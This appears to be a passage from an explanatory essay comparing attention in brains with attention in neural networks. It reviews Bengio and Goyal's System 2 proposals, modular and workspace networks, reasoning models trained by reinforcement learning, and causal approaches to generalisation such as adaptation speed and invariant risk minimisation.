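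People can also attend to a feature, such as the colour blue, wherever it appears in view. At about the same time as Posner's work, the psychologist Anne Treisman proposed that attention binds separate features into objects. On her account, people immediately notice a single red shape among black ones, but have to search for a red circle among red squares and black circles.

In recordings from animals, a neuron typically fires 20–30% more when attention is on the part of the scene it responds to, and the effect is larger in later visual areas. Attention to a feature strengthens the responses of neurons tuned to it anywhere in the visual field, and weakens those of neurons tuned to something very different. Attention mostly changes the gain, meaning that it multiplies the response. A gain of 1.25 raises 40 spikes a second to 50 but leaves a silent neuron silent. Some of the signals that control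 attention travel from the front of the brain down to the visual areas, so neuroscientists call them top-down. One source is the frontal eye field, which also helps to control eye movements. Stimulating it too weakly to move the eyes still produces effects that resemble attention.

*Modeling attention and binding in the brain through bidirectional recurrent gating* cites behavioural evidence that people generalise better when they focus on what is relevant to the task. This gives some reason to hope that attention can help machines generalise too, but only if machine attention does a similar job.

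### Where the likeness holds

The 2014 translator resembles human attention in several ways. It has limited capacity, because all the information the decoder receives about the English sentence at each step must pass through one vector, c. The decoder's current state determines what gets through, somewhat as a person's goal does, and the selection changes from word to word. The weights multiply the stored vectors, as gain multiplies a neuron's response. The division in softmax also has a rough counterpart in the brain, where many neuroscientists think attention acts through circuits in the visual cortex that divide each neuron's response by the activity of its neighbours.

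Self-attention is less similar to attention in the brain. Lindsay points out that it drops the recurrence that the brain relies on to process sequences, and has no obvious top-down signal from the task. The closest psychological parallel she finds is priming, in which one stimulus changes how people process the next. For example, people recognise "doctor" faster after "hospital" than after "school". Self-attention similarly adjusts each word's vector to its context.

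Self-attention doesn't ration processing either. For a 20-word sentence, an encoder with six layers of eight heads computes 960 weighted averages, one for each word in each head, and each can draw on all 20 words. The weights in each average must add up to 1, but the network can compute as many averages as it needs. Human attention is useful because the brain can't process everything fully, whereas self-attention compares every word with every other. (Bengio and Goyal later proposed restoring scarcity by using attention as a bottleneck between modules, as the next section explains.) The effects also differ in size, since a softmax weight can fall almost to zero, while a 20–30% gain leaves unattended stimuli well represented in the visual cortex.

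Neuroscientists usually study how top-down signals change the visual areas separately from how the brain generates those signals. *From generative AI to the brain* (Gros, 2025) contrasts this with transformers, where the parts that compute the attention weights and the parts that use them learn together, because parts trained separately develop internal codes that don't fit each other. Gros argues that a full account of attention in the brain has to include this joint learning. His contrast is with how scientists study the brain, though, and the brain itself may well learn both parts together.

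The closest matches to biological attention are in computer vision. A 2014 network that Lindsay describes worked much as eyes do. It saw only a small patch of each image at a time, sharp in the middle and blurred at the edges, and learned by reinforcement learning where to look next. A captioning network that uses soft attention to reweight regions of an image it has already processed is closer to a person attending without moving their eyes. Lindsay warns against using such weights to explain a network's answer, because they don't always account for its behaviour.

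### Looking for transformers in the brain

After the transformer's success, some neuroscientists began looking for similar computations in the brain. Their models start from the fact that attention resembles an old theory of memory. Gershman, Fiete and Irie (2025), in *Key-value memory in the brain*, begin with an early model by Teuvo Kohonen, which stores pairs of keys and values in the strengths of synapses. Whenever a key neuron and a value neuron are active together, the connection between them gets stronger:

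M = Σₙ kₙᵀ vₙ

Presenting a query q to this memory then gives

q M = Σₙ (q · kₙ) vₙ

The result is a weighted sum of the values, where each weight measures how well the query matches that value's key. For example, if the keys are (1, 0) and (0, 1) and their values are 10 and 20, the two connection strengths are 10 and 20, and a query of (0.8, 0.2) returns 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 20 = 12. The transformer adds scaling and a softmax, which make similar memories easier to tell apart.

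A memory system with separate keys and values can make its keys easy to tell apart and its values rich in detail. Gershman and colleagues compare this to a book, where the index helps a reader find a subject but doesn't explain it. They propose that the brain's keys are in the medial temporal lobe, the region that contains the hippocampus, and its values are in the neocortex. On this view, people forget mostly because they can't find a memory, and seldom because it is gone.

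Gershman and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unclear how neurons would carry this out in detail. They also review a theorem showing that any linear layer trained by gradient descent gives the same outputs as a key-value memory whose keys are the layer's past inputs and whose values are its past errors. If such an ordinary component counts as a key-value memory, finding one in the brain would not show that brains and transformers share anything special.

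Whittington, Warren and Behrens (2021), in *Relating transformers to models and neural representations of the hippocampal formation*, make a more specific connection between transformers and the hippocampus. Their networks move around a grid and predict what they will observe next. Suppose a network sees a cat, goes north to a dog, east to a frog and south to a pig. If it now goes west, it should predict the cat, even though it has never moved west from the pig. That prediction requires a rule about space that holds in every environment of this kind, including new ones.

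The team changed the transformer in three ways. Queries and keys came only from the position encodings, and values only from what the network observed. The network could look back only at earlier steps. Instead of using fixed position encodings, it computed each one from the previous encoding and the latest action, e′ = σ(e · Wₐ), where Wₐ is a learned set of weights for action a and σ is a simple nonlinear function. After training, some units in the position encodings were active at regularly spaced locations, like the grid cells found near the hippocampus in rodents. Units that held the softmax weights responded to particular places, like the hippocampus's place cells.

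Whittington and colleagues put less weight on these patterns than on the mathematics. They showed that an existing model of the hippocampus, the Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine, retrieves memories by almost the same formula as self-attention without the softmax, and that its representation of location serves as a position encoding. Their transformer also learned the task from far fewer examples than the older model, although they hadn't optimised the older model's code and do not consider the comparison fair. If the advantage is real, neuroscience gained it from engineering, since the hippocampal model was already designed to generalise to new environments, and the softmax and the rest of the transformer made it faster to train.

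Granier and Senn (2025), in *Multihead self-attention in cortico-thalamic circuits*, propose how self-attention could be computed by the cortex and the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that exchanges signals with every cortical area. In their scheme, cells in the upper layers of the cortex compare a query with a key, and their output sets the gain of deeper cells that carry the value. Each cortical area acts as one attention head, and a head that processes n items needs n groups of n small columns of cells. The whisker area of a rodent's cortex has 33 large columns, each with room for about 33 small ones of about 100 neurons. That makes roughly 100,000 neurons per head, and a mouse's cortex could hold about 100 heads.

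Such a circuit could fit, given these numbers, but that is far from evidence that it exists. Granier and Senn replace the softmax with a simpler division, since softmax looks hard for neurons to compute. Their circuit also needs copies of the same weights in many columns, which is a problem for convolution too. They suggest local learning rules that avoid the copying, but don't work out the details of how synapses would carry them out.

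### Do models attend where people look?

If machine attention works like human attention, models should give more weight to the parts of an image that people look at. *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues, 2026) tested this with image captioning. The team trained four models on the same data, pairing each of two encoders (a convolutional network and a vision transformer) with each of two decoders (a transformer and a recurrent network with the attention mechanism from 2014). They also recorded the eye movements of 49 people viewing 200 photographs. Some participants described the whole scene, and others said what a person in the picture was paying attention to.

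Each model's score is the correlation between its attention map and a person's gaze map, divided by the average correlation between two people's gaze maps. That average was only 0.25 to 0.27, because people differ a good deal in where they look.

| | Match with human gaze | Patches attended to, out of 196 | Similarity between the maps for the two tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100% | 18–26 | 0.66 |
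| Recurrent decoders | 81–89% | about 195 | 0.75–0.77 |
| Transformer decoders | 47–74% | 91–148 | 0.34–0.35 |

The older mechanism matched human gaze better, as Lindsay's comparison might suggest, but it spread its attention almost evenly over the picture. It could still score well because the correlation uses only the patches' rank order, so a tiny preference for the right region counts as much as a strong one. People concentrate on a few regions and shift their attention when the task changes. The transformer decoders came closer to people in how sharply they focused, but they shifted more between tasks than people did and often focused in the wrong place.

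Other reasons for caution are that the two decoders also differed in size and depth, and that a model receives all 196 patches at once while a person has to explore the picture. When people described the whole scene, a simple formula for visual salience that doesn't take the task into account matched their gaze about as well as the best model. The attention maps also predicted brain scans of eight other people, but least well in the parietal cortex, a region associated with directing attention. Those people kept their eyes on the centre of the screen and did a memory task, which might explain the weaker predictions there.

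The main comparisons measure how closely the models' attention resembles people's, not how good the captions are, so they don't show whether attending like a person makes a model better. Earlier evidence on image classifiers is discouraging. Christian and colleagues cite 2022 work by Thomas Fel and others, which found that as classifiers became more accurate, the image regions driving their answers overlapped less with the ones people use.

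### Giving networks top-down feedback

A more direct test is to build the brain's kind of attention into a network and see what changes. Tugsbayar, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Top-down feedback in deep neural networks leads to functional differences during audiovisual integration*, built recurrent convolutional networks with four regions for vision and three for hearing. Signals going up the hierarchy drive a region's activity, and signals coming down only multiply it:

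gain = 1 + max(0, W · feedback + b)

The gain is never below 1, so feedback can strengthen a response but cannot create or suppress one. In the "brainlike" network, visual regions drove auditory regions and auditory regions sent feedback to visual ones, a layout the team inferred from the anatomy of the human cortex. They compared it with a network in which the connections between visual and auditory regions were reversed, and with three in which those connections had random directions.

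In the visual tasks, the networks had to name an image. Sometimes the image was ambiguous and a matching sound helped, and sometimes the image was clear and the sound was misleading. The auditory tasks swapped the roles of image and sound. The brainlike network was slower than the others to use helpful sounds but quick to ignore misleading ones. In the auditory tasks, only the brainlike network and one of the random networks learned to use helpful images. When both inputs were ambiguous and disagreed, the brainlike network tended to go with the image, as people are thought to do.

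The team then let the feedback also weakly drive activity, as it seems to do in the neocortex, and compared this brainlike network with a control that had the same connections but no feedback, only driving signals. The two were about equally accurate. When the evidence was unclear, the brainlike network leaned towards vision every time, while the control's preference depended on the task and its random starting weights.

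When the networks had to switch among all four tasks, the brainlike one learned to ignore misleading sounds faster than any other, including the control. The sounds were easier to learn than the images, so some of the other networks relied on them too much. But the brainlike network was slower than the others to ignore misleading images.

eLife's published assessment of the study by Tugsbayar and colleagues calls the benefits modest and the evidence for a general framework that predicts behaviour only partial. The stimuli were simple, the datasets were small, and the likeness to human vision was qualitative. The feedback did give the networks an inductive bias that the researchers could trace to the anatomy, but whether that bias helps on new data depends on which sense is misleading in that data.

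## Bengio and Goyal's proposal for deliberate reasoning in neural networks

Soft attention began as an aid to translation, but Yoshua Bengio came to see it as a basis for machines that reason. In his 2019 lecture at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, *From System 1 Deep Learning to System 2 Deep Learning*, Bengio argued that neural networks had so far mostly mastered tasks people do intuitively, such as recognising objects. He thought attention and reinforcement learning were beginning to make reasoning and planning possible.

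Goyal and Bengio (2020) set out their full argument in *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition*. They suggested that a few principles might explain human and animal intelligence, and that networks needed more of these principles built in to generalise out of distribution. They saw a "large gap" between machines and people in this kind of generalisation, and argued that bigger datasets and more computing power alone would not close it.

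### System 1 and System 2

Someone driving home by the usual route can chat with a passenger. If roadworks block the way, the driver has to read the signs and work out a detour, and may ask the passenger to be quiet. Psychologists call the fast, automatic processing used on the familiar drive System 1, and the slow, deliberate thought needed for the detour System 2. Daniel Kahneman's work made the labels popular.

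System 1 can respond in about a tenth of a second and uses many brain areas in parallel. System 2 usually takes seconds and works through a sequence of thoughts that people can mostly put into words. It depends on System 1 to supply the candidate ideas a person considers. With practice, skills move from System 2 to System 1. A language student applies grammar rules slowly at first, later speaks fluently, and may eventually forget the rules.

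Goyal and Bengio classed the networks of their day as System 1. Those networks needed a lot of training and became excellent on data like the examples they had trained on. By contrast, a person who hears a new rule once can apply it immediately, if clumsily.

### What the argument assumes

The proposal starts from the fact that no learner generalises without assumptions, known as inductive biases. Under the no-free-lunch theorem, any algorithm that does better on some sources of data does worse on others. Goyal and Bengio add that an inductive bias works like extra training data. A good one should therefore matter most when examples are scarce, and its advantage may shrink on very large datasets, as it did for convolution.

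A learner that faces a new source of data also needs an assumption about how the new source relates to the old one. Goyal and Bengio assume that most changes come from a local intervention, an action that directly alters only one or a few variables. If somebody locks a door in a labyrinth, the best route may change completely, but only one fact about the labyrinth has changed. Their main evidence is that people can often explain a change in a single sentence. This is suggestive, but people may talk more about changes that are easy to describe. Goyal and Bengio separately treat cases where many things change at once, such as moving to another country.

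Finally, Bengio and Goyal assume that conscious thought handles only a few concepts at a time and that people can generally name those concepts. Most of what a person knows, such as how to ride a bicycle, is never put into words. Words mainly refer to this larger store of knowledge, so the proposed biases need to cover only the part people can talk about.

### The proposed biases

The network should describe the world through variables that play a causal role, such as where a ball is and whether a hand is holding it. It should also keep a separate piece of knowledge for how each variable responds to its direct causes. Suppose there are ten such pieces with 1,000 weights each. An intervention that alters one of them leaves 9,000 of the 10,000 weights correct, so a few new examples should be enough to adapt. Goyal (2020), in *Inductive Biases for Higher-Level Cognition*, summed up the expected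 gain by saying that independent mechanisms buy invariance, and invariance buys extrapolation. (An experiment in the next section uses the speed of this adaptation to work out which variable is the cause.)

Dependencies between the variables should be sparse. "If I drop the ball, it will fall on the ground" mentions very few things and still makes a strong prediction. Pixels don't behave like this, since three pixels rarely determine a fourth. In mathematical terms, the probability of a whole situation is proportional to a product of small factors:

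P(x₁, …, xₙ) ∝ f₁(x₁, x₂, x₃) · f₂(x₃, x₄) · …

Each factor scores how well the few variables in it fit together. Ten yes-or-no variables have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations, but ten factors of three variables each need only 10 × 2³ = 80 scores. The product of the factors also gives a probability to combinations that never occurred in training, which systematic generalisation requires.

Knowledge should be reusable. "If John is hungry, he looks for food" is about John, but the same rule with a variable in place of John covers everybody. Bengio (2021), in *From Conscious Processing to System 2 Deep Learning*, illustrated this with an invented object, the "zog". People who have never heard of a zog still expect it to fall when dropped, because they apply the rule they already have for balls and phones. A network could do this with attention. A rule's query specifies the kind of object the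 rule applies to, and any object with a matching key can fill the variable.

Causal chains should be short. An event may have its effect much later, but people usually link the two directly. Making such direct links should help a network learn from distant events. If a training signal shrinks by 1% at every step, only about 0.004% of it remains after 1,000 steps, whereas a direct link through memory preserves nearly all of it.

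Finally, context and goals should influence perception at every level. Someone who walks into a dark but familiar room relies on what they expect to find there. This influence is expected to make perception more robust to noise and distraction, but results from the audiovisual networks with top-down feedback only partly supported this.

Goyal and Bengio acknowledged that nobody yet knew how to implement all of this efficiently in a single system. Researchers had built and tested parts of it.

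### The consciousness prior

The earliest of these parts was a theoretical sketch. Bengio (2017), in *The Consciousness Prior*, used "conscious" only in the sense of attentive awareness, meaning information that a person can currently report and reason with, and left aside the question of subjective experience. He imagined a network with two states. One, h, is very large and summarises everything currently available to the network. The other, c, is very small and corresponds to a single thought. At each step,

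new c = C(h, old c, z)

where C is an attention mechanism that picks out a few elements of h, and z is random noise, so that the network can explore different thoughts. A further network could turn c into a sentence.

Training C is difficult because, if the reward is for accurate predictions, attention will settle on things that are trivial to predict. Bengio did not settle on an objective, but expected that the ordinary rewards of reinforcement learning could eventually work. He recommended starting with small experiments without language, to make sure that the training method alone led the network to discover useful concepts. He reported no results.

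### Modules that compete for the input

In *Recurrent Independent Mechanisms*, Goyal, Lamb and colleagues (2019) applied the idea of separate mechanisms by dividing a recurrent network into modules, each with its own state and weights. If the data come from six unrelated processes, an ordinary recurrent network with 600 units has to learn that 300,000 of its 360,000 internal connections should be zero. Six modules of 100 units leave out those connections from the start.

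At each time step, the network goes through four stages:

1. Each module forms a query from its own state and compares it with the current input and with an empty dummy item.
2. The modules that give the least weight to the dummy item win the competition. The number of winners is fixed in advance, for example four out of six.
3. The winners update their states with their own weights, and all other modules keep their states unchanged.
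4. The winners read from the states of all the modules through soft attention.

One experiment tested memory by giving the network ten random digits, then a long run of blanks, then a signal to reproduce the digits. The run was always 50 blanks in training and 200 at test. The error measure was cross-entropy, which is zero for confident, correct answers and about 2.2 per digit for an even guess among the nine possible digits. The comparison included an LSTM (a standard recurrent network with gates that control what it remembers), two recurrent networks with added memory, and a transformer.

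| Network | Error with 50 blanks | Error with 200 blanks |
|---|---|---|
| Six modules, four active | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| LSTM with 600 units | 0.00 | 3.56 |
| Neural Turing Machine (recurrent, with external memory) | 0.00 | 2.54 |
| Transformer | 0.00 | 0.54 |
| Relational Memory Core (recurrent, with attention between memory slots) | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Nine modules, three active | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Nine modules, all active | 0.03 | 0.24 |
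| One module, no competition | 0.0 | 0.2 |

Every network had learned the task at the training length, so their performance differed only on the longer sequences. The modular network's success fits the explanation behind its design, which is that inactive modules keep their contents unchanged during the blanks.

In the ablations, a single module with no competition had an error of 0.2, far better than the LSTM. A single module can't specialise, so most of the improvement over the LSTM must have come from something other than specialisation, perhaps from the module's ability to read its own state through attention. Competition accounts for the rest of the improvement. With nine modules, the error stayed at about zero when three to six were active and rose to 0.24 when all nine were. Without communication between the modules, the networks did not fully learn even the training length. Goyal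 and colleagues concluded that all the major components were necessary, which is true for reaching zero error.

The result was more modest on a harder test, in which the networks read handwritten digits one pixel at a time and then had to classify larger versions of the images. The best modular network's accuracy fell from 90.0% near the training size to 38.1% at 24×24 pixels. The other networks reached only 20% to 28% at that size, so the modules helped, but people hardly notice such a change of scale.

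### A workspace shared by the modules

These modules exchange information in pairs. In Global Workspace Theory, which inspired Goyal and Bengio, the brain's specialised modules instead share information through a common workspace. The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed the theory, and the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and others developed it into a model of the brain. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) describes the workspace as having a fixed capacity. Attention controls what enters it, and working memory keeps the contents there.

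Goyal, Didolkar and colleagues (2021), in *Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace*, turned this into a network component. The workspace is a few memory slots. The modules compete through attention to write into them, and then every module reads the result. This also reduces computation. With 100 modules, comparing every pair takes 10,000 comparisons, while writing to eight slots and reading from them takes 1,600.

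If the bottleneck matters, enlarging the workspace should eventually make the network perform worse. The team tested this by having the network predict the next frame in videos of bouncing balls. They measured how cleanly it kept each ball in a separate part of its state, with 1 as a perfect score.

| Slots in the workspace | No workspace | 2 | 4 | 5 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separation of the balls | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.49 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.35 |

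The drop at ten slots supports the idea of a limited capacity, but two slots were worse than no workspace at all. The theory gives only a rough guide to the best number of slots, which is that human working memory has fewer than ten. The best number may depend on the task.

The gains also varied a lot between tasks. In videos where a target object is sometimes hidden under other objects, a transformer with a workspace located the target 71.3% of the time, against 70.8% for an ordinary transformer, a difference about the size of the reported spread. In a maze of four rooms, Bengio reported that an agent with a workspace found the goal 96% of the time, compared with 72% for the same kind of modules without a workspace and 62% for an LSTM. The mazes were new to the agent but came from the same generator as the training mazes, so this was mainly a test of in-distribution generalisation.

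### Do modules specialise without help?

In all these networks, each module is supposed to take charge of one mechanism in the world. Natural data can't show whether this happens, because nobody knows the true mechanisms. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, therefore made data from rules they had chosen themselves. In the simplest version, each example contains two numbers and a label c for the rule, and the answer is

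y = α_c · x₁ + β_c · x₂

with different values of α and β for each rule. A network with as many modules as rules could assign one module to each. The team compared four designs, which differ in how much help they get:

- a single undivided network;
- a modular network that learns from all of the input which module to use;
- a modular network that chooses the module from the rule label alone;
- a modular network in which the researchers assigned each rule to its own module.

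They trained about 20,000 models, with between 2 and 32 rules, using simple feedforward layers, attention or recurrence. The hand-assigned network won most of the comparisons, both in and out of distribution, and its lead was largest when there were many rules. So specialisation is useful, but the ordinary modular network beat the undivided one only by a small margin, and with few rules the undivided network was often as good or better.

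Training alone did not lead the modules to specialise well. Some modules took on several rules and others did nothing, a failure that Mittal and colleagues call collapse. One of their measures is

collapse = 1 − R · (share of the work done by the least-used module)

where R is the number of modules. With four modules that each do a quarter of the work, collapse is 1 − 4 × 0.25 = 0, and if one module is never active, it is 1. Collapse got worse as the number of rules grew, and giving the network the rule label reduced it only slightly.

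This weakens the case for modules considerably, and Bengio co-wrote the study. The result may not apply fully to Recurrent Independent Mechanisms, because the modular networks in the study blended the outputs of all their modules instead of activating a fixed number of them. The out-of-distribution tests were also simple, with longer sequences or more widely spread inputs. Mittal and colleagues concluded that modular networks need further inductive biases, such as a penalty that spreads the work evenly across modules, so modularity is a less attractive shortcut than it first appeared.

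### Reasoning arrives by another route

Meanwhile, large transformers began to do System 2 tasks without any of these modules. Researchers found that language models solve multi-step problems better if they first write out the intermediate steps. Asked for 17 × 24, a model can write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, then add them to get 408. A transformer passes each word through a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited amount of computation before it answers. Each written step adds more passes through the layers, and the text stores the result for later steps.

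Reinforcement learning then taught models to produce better steps. OpenAI released o1, a model trained this way, in September 2024 without publishing the details. The Chinese company DeepSeek described its method when it released R1 in January 2025. In the simplest version, DeepSeek took a model trained only to predict text and gave it problems whose answers a program could check. The model wrote several attempts at each problem, and training made the attempts that scored above the group's average more probable and the others less probable. If one attempt in four is correct and earns a reward of 1 while the others earn 0, the average is 0.25, so the correct attempt is 0.75 above it and the others are 0.25 below.

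The reward depended on the final answer and the layout of the response, not on the steps in between. During training, the model's scores on competition mathematics rose several-fold. Its solutions also grew longer and began to include passages in which it rechecked and corrected earlier steps. The released version of R1 added some worked examples and further training stages.

By late 2026, language models were helping to settle some of the best-known open questions in mathematics. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. He released the proof in November as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, independent mathematicians announced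 that several proof-checking programs had confirmed it. In September, OpenAI had released a solution to another famous problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow.

No training set contained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so finding one required combining known ideas in new ways. Goyal and Bengio found that the systems of 2020 lacked this ability, but the "large gap" they described no longer exists in mathematics.

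### Which premises held up

The broad picture of System 2 held up well. Reasoning models work in sequence, rely on attention and use words. They also resemble the 2017 sketch in some detail. A large internal state produces one small choice at a time (the next word), which is partly random and influences the next step. Reinforcement learning trains the choices, as Bengio expected it could. System 2 also rests on System 1 in these models, since the same network can give a quick answer or write out the steps.

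Written reasoning keeps only part of the narrow bottleneck. A model writes one word at a time, but at every step it can attend to everything it has written, often thousands of words, while a person can keep only a few items in mind. Written reasoning is therefore more like thinking with a notepad than like using a workspace with a few slots.

The kind of explicit modules that Goyal and Bengio had in mind proved unnecessary for this kind of reasoning. Many large transformers, including DeepSeek's, contain parallel subnetworks called "experts", and a small routing component sends each word to a few of them. But the main purpose is to save computation, and soft attention still connects all the words freely. Mittal and colleagues had already pointed out that when such systems do well, it isn't clear whether specialisation is the reason.

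Nobody built sparse causal variables into these models either. The models may have learned something similar from text, because people write in terms of objects, actions and causes. Goyal and Bengio expected language to offer many clues about high-level concepts, but they also wanted learners to connect words to a world they could act in. Bengio had advised in 2017 that learning begin without language, whereas these models began with text.

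Goyal and Bengio's claim that scale would not be enough is harder to judge. They said that inductive biases can lie in the training method as well as the architecture, and rewarding written-out reasoning changes the method, not only the scale, so on that reading they were partly right. But the reading is generous, because most of the biases they listed played no explicit part in the change, and they had also named scaling as another way to narrow the gap.

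Bengio and Goyal's idea that a built-in bias can stand in for training data may best explain what happened. An enormous collection of human writing records a great deal of deliberate thought, so a model trained on it has less need of a built-in substitute. Built-in structure should then help mainly where data are scarce. Mittal and colleagues did not test that case, because they gave their networks an unlimited supply of fresh examples.

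## Causal structure as a guide to generalisation

Goyal and Bengio argue for separate causal mechanisms on the grounds that a model that captures causes keeps working when conditions change. For example, rain makes people open umbrellas. If the climate gets wetter, people will open umbrellas more often, but they will respond to rain as they did before. Opening an umbrella on a dry day won't make it rain.

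A causal model describes which variables influence which, so it can predict the effects of interventions. Researchers write P(rain | umbrella) for the chance of rain when one sees an open umbrella, and P(rain | do(umbrella)) for the chance of rain when somebody deliberately opens one. The first is high, while the second equals the usual chance of rain. Passive observation is enough to estimate the first probability but usually not the second.

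### Nine numbers or ninety-nine

Bengio, Deleu and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms*, proposed a way to find out which of two variables is the cause. Suppose it rains on 20% of days, and people open umbrellas on 90% of rainy days and 10% of dry ones. A model can store the chance of rain and the chance of an umbrella on rainy and dry days, or it can store the chance of an umbrella and the chance of rain with and without one. Both versions describe these days equally well. But if the chance of rain changes and people's umbrella habits don't, the first version needs only one number updated, while the second needs all three.

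| | Rain on 20% of days | Rain on 50% of days |
|---|---|---|
| **Causal direction** | | |
| Chance of rain | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Chance of an umbrella if it rains | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Chance of an umbrella if it is dry | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| **Reverse direction** | | |
| Chance of an umbrella | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| Chance of rain if there is an umbrella | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| Chance of rain if there is no umbrella | 0.03 | 0.10 |

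When A causes B and only P(A) changes, the causal model P(A)P(B|A) has less to relearn than the reverse model P(B)P(A|B). If both variables are binary, the causal model has one number to relearn and the reverse model has three. The gap grows with the number of possible values. If A and B have ten values each, P(A) takes 9 numbers, because the tenth probability must bring the total to 1. P(B|A) takes 9 numbers for each value of A, so the whole model has 99. The causal model relearns only the 9 in P(A), while the reverse model may have to relearn all 99.

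In the experiment, A was always the cause. Bengio and colleagues trained both models on plenty of data, changed P(A) at random, and let the models learn from new examples one at a time. Over 10,000 runs, the causal model typically adapted faster. Its advantage was largest in the first 10 to 20 examples, and with enough examples the two models performed equally well.

The team then turned the speed of adaptation into a training signal. Let σ(γ) = 1/(1 + e^(−γ)) be the system's current belief that A causes B, where γ can be any number. After each short run of new examples, let Δ be the log of the probability that the A→B model gave to those examples as it learned from them, minus the same quantity for the B→A model. The loss then has the slope

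σ(γ) − σ(γ + Δ)

If the belief is 50% (γ = 0) and the causal model did better by Δ = 1, the slope is 0.50 − 0.73 = −0.23, so gradient descent raises γ, which raises the belief. In the simulations, the belief rose from 50% to nearly 100% within 500 runs. This is a form of meta-learning because the system improves over many small learning tasks.

Causal representation learning tries to find the variables that take part in cause and effect, such as "rain" and "umbrella", in raw data such as pixels from a camera. Bengio and colleagues tested the simplest case, in which the system received two numbers that were a rotated mixture of A and B. Using speed of adaptation as its training signal, the system found an angle that undid the rotation and recovered the two variables. It had to learn only that angle, so the result shows that the signal can work, but not that it would work on photographs.

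### When the wrong model adapts faster

Counting the parameters a model must relearn is not a rigorous way to argue how fast it will adapt. Le Priol, Babanezhad Harikandeh and colleagues, including Bengio, pointed out in *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (2020) that the known limits on how fast gradient descent learns typically depend on the sum of the squared changes in the parameters, not on how many parameters have to change.

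The intuition holds when the change affects the cause. The team proved that, in this case, for variables with K values, the reverse model has to cover at least K times the squared distance that the causal model does.

A change to the effect can instead favour the reverse model. Suppose a lottery decides who opens an umbrella, so that umbrellas no longer depend on rain. In the example with ten values, the causal model must change all ten rows of P(B|A) to the new distribution of B. The reverse model makes that change once, in P(B), and sets its ten rows of P(A|B) to P(A), which the lottery didn't affect. If the new distribution is far from the old one, the causal model has to make ten large changes and the reverse model only one.

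In simulations with 20 values, the reverse model did learn faster after changes to the effect, at least when the team generated the probabilities as Bengio and colleagues had. The causal model's lead after changes to the cause was larger, so it stayed ahead on a balanced mix of the two. With sparser probability tables, the causal model had only a slight lead after changes to the cause. Neither model had a clear advantage after changes to the effect, where the errors were so large that they obscured the useful signal.

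*On the Generalization and Adaption Performance of Causal Models* (2022) also found that causal models adapted only slightly faster than other models that divide their knowledge into parts. Adaptation speed can therefore reveal the direction of cause, but only if the right changes happen by chance or the learner can choose them itself.

### Invariant risk minimisation

Another approach looks for what stays the same across sources of data. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) started with a problem like that of the cow on the beach. The proportion of cows photographed on grass probably varies from place to place, say 90% in one country and 80% in another. Engineers usually shuffle all their data together, which discards this information. Arjovsky and colleagues instead kept the sources apart as separate "environments" and looked for a single rule that works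 best in every environment.

They illustrated the idea with three variables. X₁ causes Y, and Y causes X₂:

Y = X₁ + noise with variance s

X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

The task is to predict Y. The best formula that uses both clues is

prediction = X₁/(s + 1) + s · X₂/(s + 1)

In an environment with s = 10, the weights are 0.09 on X₁ and 0.91 on X₂, and with s = 20 they are 0.05 and 0.95. A formula that uses only the cause, X₁, gives it a weight of 1 in every environment. Weights that change between environments are therefore a sign that a formula may rely on a spurious clue. If someone sets X₂ to a million, the formula fitted at s = 10 predicts that Y is near 909,000, while the prediction from X₁ alone does not change.

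For networks, invariant risk minimisation (IRM) adds a penalty to the usual loss:

Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ · (slope of Rₑ(w · Φ) at w = 1)² ]

Here Φ is the network, Rₑ is its average error in environment e, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The number w multiplies the network's outputs, making them more or less confident. If the outputs are already at the best scale for an environment, a small change in w doesn't affect the error there, and the penalty is zero. But a network might rely on a clue that is right 90% of the time in one environment and 80% in another, with a confidence of about 85% in both. It is then not confident enough in the first environment and too confident in the second, so the penalty is positive in both.

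The team tested this on handwritten digits. The network had to tell digits 0 to 4 apart from digits 5 to 9, but the team flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so shape could predict the label at most 75% of the time. They also coloured each digit red or green. The colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, which made it a better clue than shape. In the test environment it matched only 10% of the time.

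| Method | Accuracy in training | Accuracy in the test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey digits | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible without colour | 75% | 75% |

A network trained in the ordinary way learned to rely on colour and did far worse than guessing when the colours switched. A network trained with IRM mostly ignored colour, though it did not quite match one that never saw any.

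The method needed careful tuning. According to *Fishr* (2021), which repeats the experiment, the settings came from a random search over 50 trials, and λ was about 91,000. The guarantees were also limited. For linear models, Arjovsky and colleagues proved that invariance in the training environments carries over to all others if the training environments are numerous and varied enough. With ten input variables and a representation of rank five (roughly, one that keeps five independent combinations of the inputs), the theorem requires more than seven environments. They could not prove a similar result for nonlinear networks, although two environments were enough in the digit experiment.

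### Ordinary training catches up

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2020) showed that the gap in IRM's guarantees was serious. The paper analysed data that mixes stable features with spurious ones. In the linear case, IRM can fail unless there are more training environments than spurious features. Otherwise, some combination of spurious features can look perfectly stable across the training environments and also give a lower error than the true causes. In the nonlinear case, IRM can fail badly when the test data do not resemble the training data, which is the situation it was meant to handle.

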